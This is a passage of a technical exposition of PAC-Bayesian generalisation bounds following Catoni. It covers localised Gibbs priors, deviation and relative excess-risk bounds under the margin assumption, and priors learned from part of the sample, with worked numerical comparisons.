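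The size of the model still affects the bound, but now through ρ(r). A Gibbs posterior at inverse temperature β has an empirical risk up to d_e/β above the minimum r_min, where d_e is the empirical dimension. In a large model, the learner needs a large β to bring ρ(r) close to r_min, and a large β increases the factor 1/(1 − 2β/N).

### A bound for the sample at hand

To certify a result on one particular sample, the learner needs a deviation bound. The convexity argument is not enough, because log π[exp(−βr)] is larger than log π[exp(−βR)] on average but may be smaller on a given sample. Catoni controls the difference with a second exponential inequality, which requires changing the prior slightly.

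The change uses the function Φ with a negative index. For b = β/N, let

Φ₋(p) = (1/b) log[1 + p(e^b − 1)].

This function is concave and slightly larger than p. With N = 100,000 and β = 744, for instance, Φ₋(0.2) = 0.2006. The new prior, written π̄, reweights π by exp(−βΦ₋(R)) instead of exp(−βR). It is still independent of the sample. The reason for using Φ₋ is that, for each fixed predictor,

E[exp{β[r(θ) − Φ₋(R(θ))]}] = 1.

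This is the identity behind the basic bound, with −β in place of λ, so it limits how far the empirical risk can rise above the true risk.

Now let

D = log π[exp(−βΦ₋(R))] − log π[exp(−βr)].

The second term, with its minus sign, is the smallest value of βρ(r) + K(ρ, π) over all ρ, so it is at most βπ̄(r) + K(π̄, π). The first term equals −βπ̄(Φ₋(R)) − K(π̄, π). Adding them gives

D ≤ β π̄[r − Φ₋(R)].

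By Jensen's inequality, exp(D) is at most the average of exp{β[r − Φ₋(R)]} under π̄. Averaging over samples as well gives E[exp(D)] ≤ 1.

The basic inequality, applied with the prior π̄, says that E[exp(A)] ≤ 1 for

A = sup over ρ of { λρ[Φ(R) − r] − K(ρ, π̄) }.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality combines the two results into E[exp((A + D)/2)] ≤ 1. By Markov's inequality, A + D ≤ 2 log(1/ε) with probability at least 1 − ε. Bounding A and D separately and adding their failure probabilities would give 2 log(2/ε) instead. For ε = 0.01, the two bounds are 9.2 and 10.6.

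Expanding K(ρ, π̄) as before, the log-partition functions in it cancel those in D. What remains is

λΦ(ρ(R)) − βΦ₋(ρ(R)) ≤ B,

where B = (λ − β)ρ(r) + K(ρ, π_exp(−βr)) + 2 log(1/ε).

The learner can compute B. With α = 1 − e^(−λ/N) and γ = e^(β/N) − 1, the inequality becomes

(1 − αρ(R))(1 + γρ(R)) ≥ e^(−B/N).

This is a quadratic inequality in ρ(R). Solving it gives Catoni's Theorem 1.3.7. For any 0 < γ < α < 1 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − ε, all posteriors ρ satisfy

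ρ(R) ≤ [ √((α − γ)² + 4αγ(1 − e^(−B/N))) − (α − γ) ] / (2αγ) ≤ B / [N(α − γ)].

The last expression is the linear form. Setting λ = 2β in it gives Corollary 1.3.9, valid for β < 0.48N:

ρ(R) ≤ [βρ(r) + K(ρ, π_exp(−βr)) + 2 log(1/ε)] / (N[2 − e^(β/N) − e^(−2β/N)]).

Compared with Theorem 1.3.1, the deviation version adds 2 log(1/ε) to the complexity term and has slightly worse constants, but its guarantee holds for any posterior the learner chooses after inspecting the sample. Theorem 1.3.8 covers a predictor drawn once from ρ and used for all new patterns. Its bound replaces the divergence with the logarithm of the density of ρ with respect to π_exp(−βr).

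Theorem 1.3.5 also gives a lower deviation bound. Suppose that N = 100,000, that ρ is the Gibbs posterior at β = 1000, and that ρ(r) = 0.21. Each of the two bounds then holds with probability 0.99, and together they place ρ(R) between 0.205 and 0.218. The calculation uses neither the number of parameters nor the divergence from the flat prior.

Later work extends the technique to other settings. *Relative Information Gain and Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) proves a version for general sums of independent random variables. Its localised prior reweights a fixed distribution by the exponential of the variables' means, with a correction that serves the same purpose as Φ₋, and the empirical version replaces the means with the observed values. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022), a survey of learning problems in which the learner sees only the reward of the action taken, credits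 Catoni with the first use of Gibbs priors that depend on the data distribution. The survey applies the technique to a bound based on Bernstein's inequality, because its authors know of no way to apply it to Seeger's inequality, which has no λ.

### Where the logarithm goes

With a flat prior, the complexity term for a model of empirical dimension d_e is d_e log(eλ/d_e), which grows with the logarithm of λ. To see what happens to it in the local bound, rewrite the part of B that depends on the posterior:

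(λ − β)ρ(r) + K(ρ, π_exp(−βr)) = K(ρ, π_exp(−λr)) + ∫ from β to λ of π_exp(−ξr)(r) dξ.

The integral does not involve ρ, so the best posterior is again the Gibbs posterior at λ, for which the divergence on the right is zero. The integrand is the average empirical risk of the Gibbs posterior at inverse temperature ξ, which is at most r_min + d_e/ξ. Therefore

∫ from β to λ of π_exp(−ξr)(r) dξ ≤ (λ − β) r_min + d_e log(λ/β).

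With a flat prior, the integral starts at zero, and the part from zero to β adds d_e log(eβ/d_e). Starting the integral at β removes this contribution. If the learner keeps λ/β fixed, the complexity term is a constant multiple of d_e, however large N is.

The gain disappears if only the posterior becomes narrower. With d_e = 10 and β = 100, raising λ from 1,000 to 10,000 concentrates the posterior and doubles the complexity term from 23 to 46. If β also rises to 1,000, the term stays at 23. The cubes in the previous section behaved the same way. In the local bound, the learner can narrow both the posterior and the prior because the bound does not require knowing where the Gibbs prior is.

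The learner cannot remove the complexity term by setting β equal to λ. The denominator of the linear bound is N(α − γ), which is close to λ − β when λ and β are small compared with N. As β approaches λ, the denominator shrinks towards zero while the confidence term 2 log(1/ε) stays the same, so the confidence term contributes more to the bound.

For small λ/N the trade-off has a simple form. Let v = R(1 − R) be the variance of a single error, evaluated near the bound, and let C = d_e log(λ/β) + 2 log(1/ε). Expanding Φ and Φ₋ to second order gives

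ρ(R) − r_min ≤ about [C + v(λ² + β²)/(2N)] / (λ − β).

For a fixed ratio q = β/λ, the best λ makes the right-hand side equal to

√(2vC/N) × √(1 + q²)/(1 − q).

The flat bound has the same form with q = 0 and C = d_e log(eλ/d_e) + log(1/ε). A larger q reduces C and increases the second factor. For d_e = 10 and ε = 0.01, the best ratio is near 1/8. The second factor is then 1.15, and C is 30 for any sample size.

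### The two bounds compared

Catoni illustrates Theorem 1.3.7 with d_e = 10, r_min = 0.2, N = 1000 and ε = 0.01. He sets α = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, which correspond to λ = 693 and β = 95. For the Gibbs posterior at λ,

B = 0.2 × 598 + 10 log(693/95) + 2 log 100 = 119.6 + 19.8 + 9.2 = 148.6.

The theorem then gives ρ(R) ≤ 0.332, or 0.372 in the linear form. The flat deviation bound from the previous section, Catoni's Corollary 1.2.9, gives 0.355 at the same λ, which is nearly optimal for that bound. The table also compares the bounds at N = 100,000, with λ and β chosen to nearly minimize each bound.

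| N | Prior | λ | β | Complexity term | Confidence term | Bound on ρ(R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | flat | 693 | – | 52.4 | 4.6 | 0.355 |
| 1,000 | local | 693 | 95 | 19.8 | 9.2 | 0.332 |
| 100,000 | flat | 9,950 | – | 79.0 | 4.6 | 0.217 |
| 100,000 | local | 5,950 | 744 | 20.8 | 9.2 | 0.211 |

From 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the flat complexity term grows by half, while the local one hardly changes. The effect on the bounds is smaller, because the distance between the bound and 0.2 depends on the square root of the complexity and confidence terms together, and the local bound has twice the confidence term and the extra factor of about 1.15. At N = 1000, localisation reduces this distance from 0.155 to 0.132, or by 15%. At N = 100,000, it reduces the distance from 0.0167 to 0.0115, or by 31%. The advantage continues to grow with N, but only as the square root of a logarithm,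 and would be about 39% at ten million examples.

Most of the improvement at N = 1000 depends on solving the quadratic inequality exactly. The linear form of the local bound gives 0.372, which is larger than the flat bound, so Catoni keeps the non-linear form.

### Setting λ and β

The theorem holds for values of λ and β that the learner fixes before seeing the data. The values in the table depend on r_min and d_e, so a learner who picked them after looking at the sample would lose the theorem's guarantee. The learner can instead choose them from experience with similar problems or use the grid from the flat bound.

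Choosing λ from a grid adds a larger term to the local bound than to the flat one, because the tolerance enters the local bound through 2 log(1/ε). Suppose the learner fixes the ratio λ/β = 8 in advance and lets λ range over powers of two. At λ = 2^k, this adds 2 log((k + 1)(k + 2)) to B, or about 10.7 at λ = 8,192. The extra term in the flat bound is half as large. For the example with N = 100,000, the local bound rises to 0.214 and the flat one stays at 0.217 after rounding. For N = 1000, they are 0.352 and 0.370. The local bound is still smaller in both cases, but letting λ and β vary independently would require a second grid, which would add another term.

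The grid's extra term is minor in theory because it grows only like log log N, which is 2.4 for N = 100,000, but it matters to a practitioner comparing actual numbers. In the example above, the grid adds half as much to B as the model's ten dimensions do. Audibert and Catoni (2009), in *Risk bounds in linear regression through PAC-Bayesian truncation*, quote a localised result for least-squares regression that contains a log log N term. They call the term unimportant and note that a fixed temperature would remove it in their case.

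Alquier writes that localisation has a practical drawback, which is that it requires calibrating two parameters. As of 2021, he knew of no application of the technique to neural networks. A single Gibbs prior over a union of models of different sizes can also bring the logarithm back, so the learner has to localise within each model separately.

### When the flat bound is smaller

Catoni (2006), in *PAC-Bayesian inductive and transductive learning*, the preprint of the monograph, warns that the more elaborate results are usually only asymptotic improvements and give looser bounds for small samples. He does not present local bounds as a replacement for flat ones. The monograph repeats the warning. Whether a sample is small depends on the ratio of the number of examples to the model's complexity, roughly its number of parameters. Catoni has images, speech and DNA in mind, so he suspects that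 practitioners will often have small samples, and he advises them to try the simplest bounds first.

This is because the bounds have different constants. For the Gibbs posterior at inverse temperature β, the flat bound on the average risk has a factor of about 1/(1 − β/2N), and the local bound has 1/(1 − 2β/N). With N = 1000 and β = 100, these are 1.05 and 1.25. If the average empirical risk is 0.3, the local bound is 0.375. The flat bound is lower than this if the posterior's average divergence from the flat prior is less than 5.6, and higher otherwise.

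The simplest local bounds need many examples before they become competitive. One of them limits the average risk of the Gibbs posterior, at the best λ, by

R_min + 4d/N + 2√(2dR_min/N + 4d²/N²),

where d is the dimension of the model and R_min its lowest risk. It comes from applying the local argument with λ = 2β and using the fact that the Gibbs prior has an average risk of at most R_min + d/β. For d = 10, R_min = 0.2 and N = 1000, Catoni obtains 0.373, while the flat bound on the average was 0.348. The two are equal somewhere between 3,000 and 4,000 examples, or 300 to 400 per dimension. At 100,000 examples the local bound is 0.213 and the flat one 0.216.

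Corollary 1.3.9, the simple deviation bound, does worse than the flat bound. Catoni reports 0.475 for his example with β = 100, against the flat bound's 0.355. Even at N = 100,000 and with the best β, the corollary gives 0.219, slightly above the flat 0.217. The restriction to λ = 2β and the linear approximation remove the logarithm, but together they loosen the bound more than its removal tightens it.

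With Theorem 1.3.7 and well-chosen parameters, the local bound is already smaller than the flat bound at N = 100 for d_e = 10 and r_min = 0.2 (0.64 against 0.66). The flat bound is smaller only below about 50 examples, where both exceed 0.78 and are too large to be useful. For a model of this dimension, the small-sample warning therefore applies mainly to the simplified versions.

The sharp version can also be looser than the flat bound on large samples if the model is very simple. Localisation doubles the confidence term, so it can only help if it removes more than log(1/ε) (4.6 for ε = 0.01) from the complexity term. With d_e = 1, r_min = 0.2 and N = 1000, the flat bound is 0.265 and the best local bound is 0.271. The local bound drops below the flat bound somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

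For the four predictors used earlier, no choice of λ and β makes the local bound smaller than the flat one. The flat bound's complexity term is at most log 4 ≈ 1.39, so there is too little to reduce. With λ = 234 and β = 30, the local bound is 0.274, compared with 0.246 for the flat bound.

### The square root that remains

Localisation removes the logarithm from the complexity term but does not generally give a fast rate. In the bound on the average above, the term 2√(2dR_min/N) dominates for large N whenever R_min is positive, so the excess risk is of order √(d/N). Alquier gives the same order for bounded losses in general with a localised prior, and √(d log N/N) with a uniform prior on a bounded set of parameters.

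When the best predictor makes no errors (R_min = 0), the square root disappears and the bound becomes 8d/N, a fast rate without a logarithm. The deviation bounds improve similarly. If r_min is 0 instead of 0.2, with d_e = 10, N = 1000 and ε = 0.01 as before, the flat bound is 0.073 and the local bound is 0.048, for suitable λ and β.

When R_min is positive, the square root comes from the noise in each predictor's error count, and changing the prior does not change this noise. The local bounds above control each risk separately, but a bound on the difference between two risks can cancel the noise that good predictors share.

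## Relative bounds on the gap to the best predictor

The simplest relative bounds compare the risk of the posterior with that of a fixed predictor, usually the best one in the model.

### Why a difference is easier to estimate than a level

Suppose two binary classifiers each err on 20% of new patterns and disagree on 1%. Where they disagree, exactly one is wrong, so each errs alone on 0.5% of patterns and both err on 19.5%. On a sample of 1,000, each makes about 200 errors, with a standard deviation of √(1000 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 12.6. The difference between the two counts depends only on the ten or so patterns where they disagree, and its standard deviation is √(1000 × 0.01) ≈ 3.2. If the classifiers erred independently, this standard deviation would be 17.9, and estimating the difference in error rates with the same precision would take 32 times as many examples.

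Let θ* be the best predictor in the model, with risk R_min. The inequalities below also hold for any other reference predictor fixed before the sample is drawn. For a predictor θ and example i, the difference ψ_i equals 1 if only θ errs, −1 if only θ* errs, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is the excess risk R′(θ) = R(θ) − R(θ*), and its average over the sample is r′(θ) = r(θ) − r(θ*).

The mean of ψ² is the disagreement distance M′(θ), the probability that exactly one of the two predictors errs. Its empirical version m′(θ) is the fraction of the sample on which this happens. The variance of ψ is M′ − R′², so at most M′. In binary classification, M′ equals D(θ, θ*), the probability that the two predictors disagree. With three or more labels, M′ can be smaller than D, because the predictors can disagree and both be wrong.

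Catoni credits Jean-Yves Audibert's 2004 dissertation with starting the study of relative PAC-Bayesian bounds. In *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits*, Audibert (2010) lists among his contributions the use of these bounds to design estimators with minimax rates, the best rates achievable in the worst case. The dissertation relied on a bound whose noise term is about λ/(2N) times the average variance of the loss under the posterior. This bound offers little advantage for a single risk, since Audibert finds that his bound, Seeger's and Catoni's are all similar when the posterior concentrates on low-risk predictors. However, the variance of the difference in loss between θ and θ* can vanish as θ approaches θ*, even when θ* makes many errors.

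### Two inequalities for the difference

Catoni repeats the derivation of the basic bound with ψ in place of the error indicator. An error indicator takes two values, so its mean determines its distribution. The difference takes three values, and its distribution depends on two numbers, p = R′ and m = M′. It equals 1 with probability (m + p)/2, −1 with probability (m − p)/2, and 0 otherwise. With a = λ/N, independence gives

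E[exp(−λr′(θ))] = [1 − m + m cosh(a) − p sinh(a)]^N.

Define the function

Ψ(p, m) = −(1/a) log{1 − sinh(a)[p − m tanh(a/2)]}.

The right-hand side of the previous equation is then exp(−λΨ(R′, M′)). For small a, Ψ(p, m) is close to p − (a/2)(m − p²), so the correction is proportional to the variance of the difference. In the basic bound it was proportional to R(1 − R), the variance of a single error. Averaging over a prior π and applying the same identity for the supremum over posteriors gives Theorem 1.4.2:

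E[exp{ sup over ρ of ( λρ[Ψ(R′, M′) − r′] − K(ρ, π) ) }] ≤ 1.

This inequality compares the observed r′ with two unknowns, R′ and M′. To replace M′ with the observed m′, Catoni works with the factors 1 − aψ_i instead of exp(−aψ_i). The average of their product is simple because the examples are independent:

E[(1 − aψ_1) × … × (1 − aψ_N)] = (1 − aR′)^N.

Since ψ_i is always −1, 0 or 1, the logarithm of each factor is an exact combination of ψ_i and its square:

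log(1 − aψ_i) = −½ log[(1 + a)/(1 − a)] ψ_i + ½ log(1 − a²) ψ_i².

Setting a = tanh(γ/N) turns the two coefficients into −γ/N and −log cosh(γ/N). The usual steps then lead to Theorem 1.4.3. With Markov's inequality, it implies that for any γ > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − ε, all posteriors satisfy

−N log[1 − tanh(γ/N) ρ(R′)] ≤ γρ(r′) + N log cosh(γ/N) ρ(m′) + K(ρ, π) + log(1/ε).

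When γ is small compared with N, this is roughly

ρ(R′) ≤ ρ(r′) + (γ/2N) ρ(m′) + [K(ρ, π) + log(1/ε)]/γ.

Suppose two classifiers, both fixed before the sample is drawn, each make 200 errors on 1,000 examples, and on ten of these examples exactly one of them errs. The divergence is zero because neither classifier was selected using the sample. With γ = 780 and ε = 0.01, the exact inequality shows that the risk of the first exceeds that of the second by at most 0.0113. Separate bounds on the two risks would only limit the difference to about 0.08.

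According to *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* (2022), Seeger's inequality suits these three-valued differences poorly, and several later bounds handle them better. One, by Seldin and colleagues (2012), requires knowing the variance. Tolstikhin and Seldin (2013) made it computable by adding a second inequality that bounds the variance from the sample. Catoni's Theorem 1.4.3 needs only one inequality, because m′ already appears in it.

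### Where the localised prior enters

To find out how fast the excess risk falls, Catoni derives a bound on its average over samples. He applies Theorem 1.4.2 with a localised prior μ, which reweights a flat prior π by

exp{−λΨ(R′, M′) + δR′}, for some δ > 0.

When λ/N is small, this is roughly a Gibbs prior at inverse temperature λ − δ, and like the Gibbs prior it does not depend on the sample. The divergence from it expands as

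K(ρ, μ) = K(ρ, π) + λρ[Ψ(R′, M′)] − δρ(R′) + log π[exp{−λΨ(R′, M′) + δR′}].

Inserting this into the theorem cancels the non-linear term λρ[Ψ(R′, M′)] and leaves

δ E[ρ(R′)] ≤ E[λρ(r′) + K(ρ, π)] + log π[exp{−λΨ(R′, M′) + δR′}].

The first term on the right equals E[K(ρ, π_exp(−λr))] − E[log π[exp(−λr′)]]. By the convexity argument from the local bounds, the second part, −E[log π[exp(−λr′)]], is at most −log π[exp(−λR′)]. The only remaining difficulty is the M′ inside Ψ.

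Catoni handles M′ with the expected margin function,

φ(x) = sup over θ of [M′(θ) − xR′(θ)], for x ≥ 0.

By definition, M′ ≤ xR′ + φ(x) for every predictor. If φ(x) is small for a moderate x, predictors whose errors often differ from those of θ* must have a clearly higher risk than θ*. φ is never negative, because M′ and R′ are both zero at θ = θ*.

Replacing M′ with xR′ + φ(x) leaves a Gibbs prior at inverse temperature β, where β is approximately λ − xλ²/(2N) − δ. The difference between the two log-partition functions becomes an integral of average excess risks, as in the local bounds. The result is Corollary 1.4.6. For 0 ≤ β < λ − xλ²/(2N),

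E[ρ(R)] − R_min ≤ { I + E[K(ρ, π_exp(−λr))] + φ(x)λ²/(2N) } / [λ − xλ²/(2N) − β],

where I = ∫ from β to λ of [π_exp(−αR)(R) − R_min] dα.

As in the local bounds, the divergence is zero for the Gibbs posterior at λ, and the integral is at most d log(λ/β), or d log(eλ/d) for the flat prior (β = 0).

In the local bounds, the noise term is proportional to R(1 − R)λ²/N, so λ can grow only as √N when R_min is positive. In Corollary 1.4.6, one part of the noise is proportional to the excess risk, and moving it to the left-hand side only reduces the denominator. The other part is φ(x)λ²/(2N). If φ(x) is zero for some x, λ can grow in proportion to N.

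### The margin assumption and label noise

Corollary 1.4.6 holds without any assumption about how risk relates to disagreement, but a rate requires one. Mammen and Tsybakov's margin assumption is that, for some constants c > 0 and κ ≥ 1, every predictor in the model satisfies

R(θ) − R(θ*) ≥ c D(θ, θ*)^κ.

The constants depend on how noisy the labels are near the decision boundary. Let p(x) be the probability that pattern x has the label "yes", and suppose that θ* always predicts the more likely label. Where another predictor disagrees with θ*, it predicts the less likely label, so its chance of error exceeds that of θ* by |2p(x) − 1|. Its excess risk is therefore the probability of disagreement multiplied by the average of |2p(x) − 1| over the patterns on which the two disagree.

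In the earlier example of threshold predictors, the patterns are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the best threshold is 1/2, so the disagreement D is the threshold's distance from 1/2.

- **κ = 1.** Suppose that p(x) jumps from 1/4 to 3/4 at the best threshold. Then |2p(x) − 1| is 1/2 everywhere and the excess risk is D/2, so c = 0.5. In general, κ = 1 when the label probabilities stay a fixed distance away from 1/2 and θ* predicts the likelier label. Labels without noise are the extreme case, with c = 1.
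- **κ = 2.** Suppose that p(x) rises in a straight line from 1/4 to 3/4. Labels close to the threshold are then almost coin flips, and a small error in the threshold costs little. The excess risk is D²/2, so again c = 0.5.
- **Large κ.** If p(x) is nearly flat around 1/2, labels are close to coin flips over a wide band. With κ = 10 and c = 0.5, a predictor that disagrees with the best one on half of all patterns may have an excess risk of only 0.0005.

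For ranking problems, *PAC-Bayesian AUC classification and scoring* (2014) states the assumption as a requirement that the mean squared difference in loss be at most C × (excess risk)^(1/κ) for a constant C ≥ 1. This form also allows κ to be infinite. The upper bound is then C, so the assumption always holds for differences between −1 and 1.

Low label noise does not guarantee the margin assumption if the model lacks the predictor that always chooses the more likely label. Two predictors in the model may then tie for the lowest risk while disagreeing on some patterns, in which case the assumption fails for every c and κ. The bound with φ still applies. Alquier uses a related condition, the Bernstein assumption, which also covers other losses.

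### From the margin assumption to a rate

When κ = 1, M′ ≤ D ≤ R′/c, so φ(1/c) = 0 and the last noise term disappears. Catoni takes x = 1/c, λ = cN/2 and β = cN/4. The denominator is then cN/2 − cN/8 − cN/4 = cN/8, and the integral is at most d log 2. For the Gibbs posterior at λ,

E[ρ(R)] − R_min ≤ 8 log(2) d/(cN) ≈ 5.55 d/(cN).

The rate is fast even though the best predictor may err often. With d = 10, c = 0.5 and N = 100,000, the relative bound on the average excess risk is 0.0011, while the simple local bound on the average is 0.013 if R_min is 0.2. With N = 1000, the relative bound is 0.111. Tuning λ and β would reduce the constant only from 5.55 to about 4.9.

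Most of this improvement comes from comparing risks, but localising the prior also tightens the bound. With a flat prior (β = 0) and the best λ, the same corollary gives a bound of 0.0038 at N = 100,000, more than three times the bound with a localised prior. The flat-prior bound is of order (d log N)/N, because λ rises with N while β stays at 0.

A tie weakens the bound gradually. Suppose another predictor has the same risk as θ*, on 1% of patterns exactly one of the two errs, and φ(2) equals this 0.01. With the best λ and β, the bound at N = 100,000 is 0.0028, compared with 0.0010 when φ(2) = 0. For very large N, the bound again decreases slowly, at a rate of order √(φ(2)d/N), but with φ(2) = 0.01 in place of the local bound's R_min = 0.2.

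When κ > 1, the margin assumption limits φ without making it zero. Maximising D − xcD^κ over D gives

φ(x) ≤ (1 − 1/κ)(κcx)^(−1/(κ−1)).

Catoni now sets β = λ/2 and x = N/(2λ), which makes the denominator λ/4. The bound becomes

E[ρ(R)] − R_min ≤ 4 log(2) d/λ + (1 − 1/κ)(κc)^(−1/(κ−1)) (2λ/N)^(κ/(κ−1)).

The first term is the complexity and falls with λ. The second is the noise and rises with λ. For κ = 2, for example, it is λ²/(cN²), so the best λ grows as N^(2/3) and the bound falls as N^(−2/3). For general κ, the best value is

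λ = ½ [8 log(2) d]^((κ−1)/(2κ−1)) (κc)^(1/(2κ−1)) N^(κ/(2κ−1)).

Substituting it gives Corollary 1.4.7:

E[ρ(R)] − R_min ≤ (2 − 1/κ)(κc)^(−1/(2κ−1)) × (8 log(2) d/N)^(κ/(2κ−1)).

At κ = 1 the formula agrees with the earlier result. For d = 10 and c = 0.5 it gives the following values:

| κ | Rate in N | λ at N = 100,000 | Bound at N = 1,000 | Bound at N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N^(−1) | 25,000 | 0.111 | 0.0011 |
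| 2 | N^(−2/3) | 4,110 | 0.218 | 0.010 |
| 3 | N^(−3/5) | 2,700 | 0.271 | 0.017 |
| 10 | N^(−10/19) | 1,560 | 0.381 | 0.034 |

Halving the bound takes twice the data when κ = 1, 2.8 times as much when κ = 2, and nearly four times as much when κ is large. Catoni reports that the exponent κ/(2κ − 1) is minimax, meaning that no estimator can improve it in the worst case the assumptions allow. The corollary adds explicit constants that hold at any sample size.

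A bound with a better exponent can still be larger. For R_min = 0.2 and N = 100,000, the simple local bound on the excess risk is 0.013, below the relative bounds for κ = 3 and κ = 10. At N = 10,000, the local bound is slightly smaller than even the relative bound for κ = 2 (0.044 against 0.047). The relative formula limits the noise through the margin assumption and does not shrink when R_min is low.

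The table also keeps d fixed, although d depends on the shape of the risk. If disagreement grows in proportion to the distance between parameters, and if the excess risk grows as the κ-th power of that distance, then d is about the number of parameters divided by κ. So d = 10 corresponds to ten parameters when κ = 1 and to twenty when κ = 2.

### Replacing the unknown reference

The learner does not know θ*, and so cannot compute r′ or m′. Catoni replaces θ* with the predictor θ̂ that has the lowest empirical risk. Write m′(θ, θ̂) for the fraction of examples on which exactly one of θ and θ̂ errs. This quantity obeys the triangle inequality, so

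m′(θ, θ*) ≤ m′(θ, θ̂) + m′(θ̂, θ*).

The last term is still unknown, but a supremum over all possible θ* covers it. This leads to an empirical margin function,

φ̄(x) = sup over θ of { m′(θ, θ̂) − x[r(θ) − r(θ̂)] }.

For the four predictors with empirical risks 0.20, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.50, θ̂ is A. Suppose B, C and D differ from A in their errors on 4%, 15% and 50% of the sample. Then φ̄(1) is 0.20, because of D, while φ̄(2) is zero. On this sample, the predictors behave as if κ = 1 and c = 0.5.

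Theorem 1.4.13 gives a deviation bound on the excess risk using empirical margin functions. Its complexity term is the empirical dimension d_e times the logarithm of a ratio of inverse temperatures. Its confidence term contains 2 log(1/ε), as in the local deviation bound. The theorem does not require c or κ.

The theorem also lets the learner compare two models, one contained in the other, by taking the best predictor in the smaller model as the reference. If the upper bound on the difference in risk is negative, then, at the chosen confidence level, the posterior on the larger model has lower risk than every predictor in the smaller one.

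Catoni argues that the empirical bound should be much looser than the bound on the average only when the sample is a harder learning problem than the distribution it came from, because the two bounds have the same form, with the sample in place of the true distribution. He does not prove that the empirical margin function stays close to φ. When some predictor fits the sample perfectly, m′(θ, θ̂) = r(θ) and φ̄(1) = 0, so severe overfitting does not make the empirical margin function become very large. But he warns that taking a supremum over all predictors may be unsafe in very complex models.

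### What relative bounds leave unknown

A small excess risk does not certify a low error rate. A posterior whose error rate is within 0.0011 of the best predictor's could still err on 5% or 30% of new patterns, depending on how good the best predictor is. Catoni notes that nobody can estimate the error rate R more precisely than about √(R/N), which is 0.0014 for R = 0.2 and N = 100,000. Relative bounds do not change this limit, and certifying an error rate still requires a flat or local deviation bound.

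Corollary 1.4.7 also doesn't give the learner a usable inverse temperature, because its λ depends on c and κ. A wrong guess can make the bound much looser. At N = 100,000, with d = 10 and c = 0.5, the value λ = 25,000 is suitable for κ = 1. If κ is actually 2, the bound from Corollary 1.4.6 is about 0.036 at this λ, even with the best β and x, whereas a suitable λ gives 0.010. Conversely, if λ = 4,110 is chosen for κ = 2 but κ is actually 1, the bound triples from 0.0011 to 0.0033.

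The table compares the three kinds of bound on the average risk of a Gibbs posterior. All three assume a finite dimension d. The last two columns show the limits on the excess risk for d = 10 and R_min = 0.2, with c = 0.5 in the relative bounds. The local figures come from the simple version of the local bound.

| Bound | Quantity bounded | Further assumption | Order of the excess risk | N = 1,000 | N = 100,000 |
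|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | risk | none | √(R_min d log(N/d)/N) + d log(N/d)/N | 0.148 | 0.016 |
| Local | risk | none | √(R_min d/N) + d/N | 0.173 | 0.013 |
| Relative, κ = 1 | excess risk | margin | d/N | 0.111 | 0.0011 |
| Relative, κ = 2 | excess risk | margin | (d/N)^(2/3) | 0.218 | 0.010 |
| Relative, general κ | excess risk | margin | (d/N)^(κ/(2κ−1)) | – | – |

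## Other ways to bring the prior close to the posterior

Catoni's local bound uses the whole sample both to fit the posterior and to certify it, but it doubles the confidence term and requires two inverse temperatures. Other methods also bring the prior close to the posterior, and nearly all certificates for neural networks rely on one of them. These methods have their own drawbacks, such as leaving fewer examples for the bound or adding noise to the training.

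### A Gibbs posterior and a Gibbs prior at the same temperature

Catoni's bound holds for any posterior. Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor, in *Tighter PAC-Bayes bounds through distribution-dependent priors* (2013), considered only the Gibbs posterior ρ at inverse temperature β and used the Gibbs prior π_β at the same β. The two distributions differ only because r differs from R, so the difference between r and R directly limits their divergence.

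Adding the divergences in both directions cancels the normalising constants:

K(ρ, π_β) + K(π_β, ρ) = β{[ρ(R) − ρ(r)] − [π_β(R) − π_β(r)]}.

Seeger's inequality, with π_β as the prior, limits both brackets at once. Let ℓ = log(2√N/ε), and write K for K(ρ, π_β). Because the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions is at least twice the squared difference of their parameters, the first bracket is at most √((K + ℓ)/2N) with probability at least 1 − ε. The second bracket concerns the prior itself, whose divergence from itself is zero, so it is at least −√(ℓ/2N). Dropping K(π_β, ρ), which is never negative, leaves

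K ≤ (β/√(2N)) × (√(K + ℓ) + √ℓ).

Since K is the product of √(K + ℓ) − √ℓ and √(K + ℓ) + √ℓ, we can divide by the second factor. This gives √(K + ℓ) ≤ √ℓ + β/√(2N), and squaring gives

K(ρ, π_β) ≤ β√(2ℓ/N) + β²/(2N).

The constants in the published version may differ slightly. The right-hand side does not depend on the model, so the limit is the same for any number of parameters.

With N = 1000, β = 100 and ε = 0.01, ℓ is 8.75 and the divergence is at most 13.2 + 5 = 18.2. In the earlier example with d_e = 10 and r_min = 0.2, this Gibbs posterior has an empirical risk of at most 0.3, so Seeger's inequality gives ρ(R) ≤ 0.412. The best β is near 150 and lowers the bound to about 0.40. For the same model, the flat bound was 0.355 and Catoni's local bound was 0.332. With 100,000 examples, this bound is 0.219, the flat bound is 0.217 and Catoni's local bound is 0.211.

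The bound is loose here because its limit on the divergence grows with β², and a learner needs a large β to fit the data well. The bound has no log β term, so it eventually falls below the flat bound, but by the same calculation only with more than ten million examples.

The same problem occurs with a neural network. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020), by Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, quotes values that Dziugaite and Roy computed in 2018 for a network trained on MNIST. At β = 3,000, the network had a test error of 0.12 and the bound of Lever and colleagues was 0.26. At β = 100,000, the test error fell to 0.06, but the bound rose to 1, making it uninformative.

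### Learning the prior on part of the sample

A simpler method is to divide the sample in two. The learner uses the first part to choose a prior and evaluates the bound on the second. The prior is independent of the second part, so the basic theory applies with N replaced by the size of that part. Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor proposed this in *Tighter PAC-Bayes bounds* (2006) and found that evaluating the bound on fewer examples sometimes outweighs the benefit of a better prior.

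The cubes from the earlier section show when splitting the sample gives a tighter bound. The posterior is again uniform on a cube of side 1/√N. Suppose the learner can use half the sample to place a prior cube of side 2/√(N/2) that contains the posterior cube. The divergence is then d log(2√2) ≈ 1.04d for any N, compared with (d/2) log N for the flat prior. The table gives the bounds from Seeger's inequality for ρ(r) = 0.2 and ε = 0.01.

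| d | N | K, flat prior | Bound on whole sample | K, learned prior | Bound on half the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.5 | 0.267 | 1.0 | 0.285 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 34.5 | 0.333 | 10.4 | 0.323 |
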